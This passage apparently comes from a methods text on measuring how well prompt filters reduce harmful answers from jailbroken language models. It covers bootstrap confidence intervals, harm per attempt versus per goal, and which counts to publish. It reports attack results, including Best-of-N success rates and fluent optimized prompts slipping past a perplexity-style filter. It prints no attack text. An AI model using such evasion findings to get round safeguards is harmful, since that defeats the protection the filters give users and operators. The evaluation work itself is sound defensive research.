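| Harm recall | 4/27 = 15% | 6% to 32% |
| Rise in the harm rate after filtering | 8.4 points | 2.5 to 14.3 points |

The intervals for the base harm rate and the admitted harm rate mostly overlap, but the interval for the rise excludes zero. A set of prompts that happened to contain more successful attacks would usually raise both rates, so their difference varies less than the separate intervals suggest. For the same reason, an evaluator comparing two filters on the same prompts should calculate an interval for the difference between the filters.

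The usual method for the whole curve is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 100 goals (the underlying harmful requests) at random with replacement, keeps every prompt and answer for each goal drawn, and recalculates the curve. After repeating this a few thousand times, they take the middle 95% of the values at each fraction blocked.

Drawing goals instead of prompts matters when a test set contains several versions of each request, because some requests succeed much more often than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked 100 requests three times each. In their statistical model, the choice of request explained 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. With no safeguard, the outcomes of two runs had a correlation of 0.62, so the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 300/(1 + 2 × 0.62), or 134, independent attempts.

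Their published interval for the 74% undefended success rate runs from 69% to 79%, about what 300 independent attempts would give. If the 100 requests are treated as a sample of harmful requests in general, allowing for the correlation widens the interval to roughly 67% to 81%. Grouping can also narrow intervals. In Luo and colleagues' tests on paraphrased, translated and encoded prompts, resampling by source prompt made the intervals 6% narrower.

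Neighbouring points on one curve are strongly correlated because they share most of their prompts. If the evaluator repeatedly drew new sets of prompts, the number of harmful answers remaining after blocking 40 prompts would have a correlation of about 0.94 with the number remaining after blocking 50.

The bootstrap intervals also apply to one threshold at a time, so the whole curve will lie inside them less than 95% of the time. To build a band that covers the whole curve, the evaluator can record each resampled curve's largest standardized deviation from the original curve and use the 95th percentile of those deviations to set the band's width.

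None of these intervals corrects for choosing a threshold on the same prompts used to report its results. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of their prompts, with a 10% limit on the benign refusal rate, but the rate was 14% on the remaining prompts.

### Harm per attempt and harm per goal

Users can try several prompts to get the same thing, so an operator needs to know whether each row of the data represents an attempt or a goal. Harm per attempt is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of prompts submitted. Harm per goal is the share of goals for which at least one attempt produced a harmful answer. The two can differ unless each goal gets a single attempt, as it does in the running example.

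A filter can greatly change the rate of harmful answers per admitted attempt without changing the rate per goal. Suppose users have 100 harmful goals. For 90 of them, they try once and fail. For the other 10, they try ten times and succeed on the last attempt. That makes 10 harmful answers in 190 attempts, or 5.3%. If a filter blocks 80 of the failed attempts on those 10 goals and the users carry on as before, the rate per admitted attempt rises to 10/110, or 9.1%, while the rate per goal stays at 10%.

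Repeated attempts can also erase most of a filter's benefit. In the running example, the filter reduces total harm from 27 to 23 per 100 attempts. If attempts were independent and had these chances of success, the share of goals that succeed within ten attempts would fall only from 96% to 93%. Real attempts are somewhere between this case and one where the outcome depends entirely on the goal, so that retrying never helps and the share falls from 27% to 23%.

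Luo and colleagues report a 94% success rate for Best-of-N, counting an attack as successful if any of its many variants works. That rate measures harm per goal, so it can't be compared directly with the 27% for single wrapped prompts. An operator who wants to estimate harm per goal from live logs would have to work out which prompts have the same goal, and people who switch accounts will make the estimate too low.

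Recorded attempts also leave out how attackers would adapt to the filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. It stopped all 100 prompts that ended in the same nonsensical suffix, but none of 100 fluent prompts optimized to get past it. A curve drawn from the suffix attacks alone would have made the filter appear to eliminate the harm.

### The counts to publish

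To rebuild both curves for a test set, a reader needs the total number of prompts N and, for each threshold, the number blocked n and the number of harmful answers c among the rest. One of the thresholds must block nothing, since that row gives the base harm rate. A few more counts let the reader compare benign costs and see which outcomes are missing:

| Count | Running example, 5% setting |
|---|---|
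| Harmful prompts submitted | 100 |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 35 |
| Harmful answers among admitted prompts | 23 |
| Blocked prompts answered offline | 35 |
| Harmful answers among those | 4 |
| Benign prompts tested | 387 |
| Benign prompts blocked | 22 |
| Goals, and attempts per goal | 100, with 1 each |
| Prompts without a label because of errors, another filter or a judge's refusal | none reported |

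The evaluator should give these counts separately for each source of prompts, so that readers can detect a change in the mix like the one in the Jev study, and should also name the target model, the decoding method and the judge. A file with one row per prompt, listing its score, harm label, source and goal number, would let readers draw the curves at every threshold and calculate their own intervals. The evaluator would not need to publish any harmful text.
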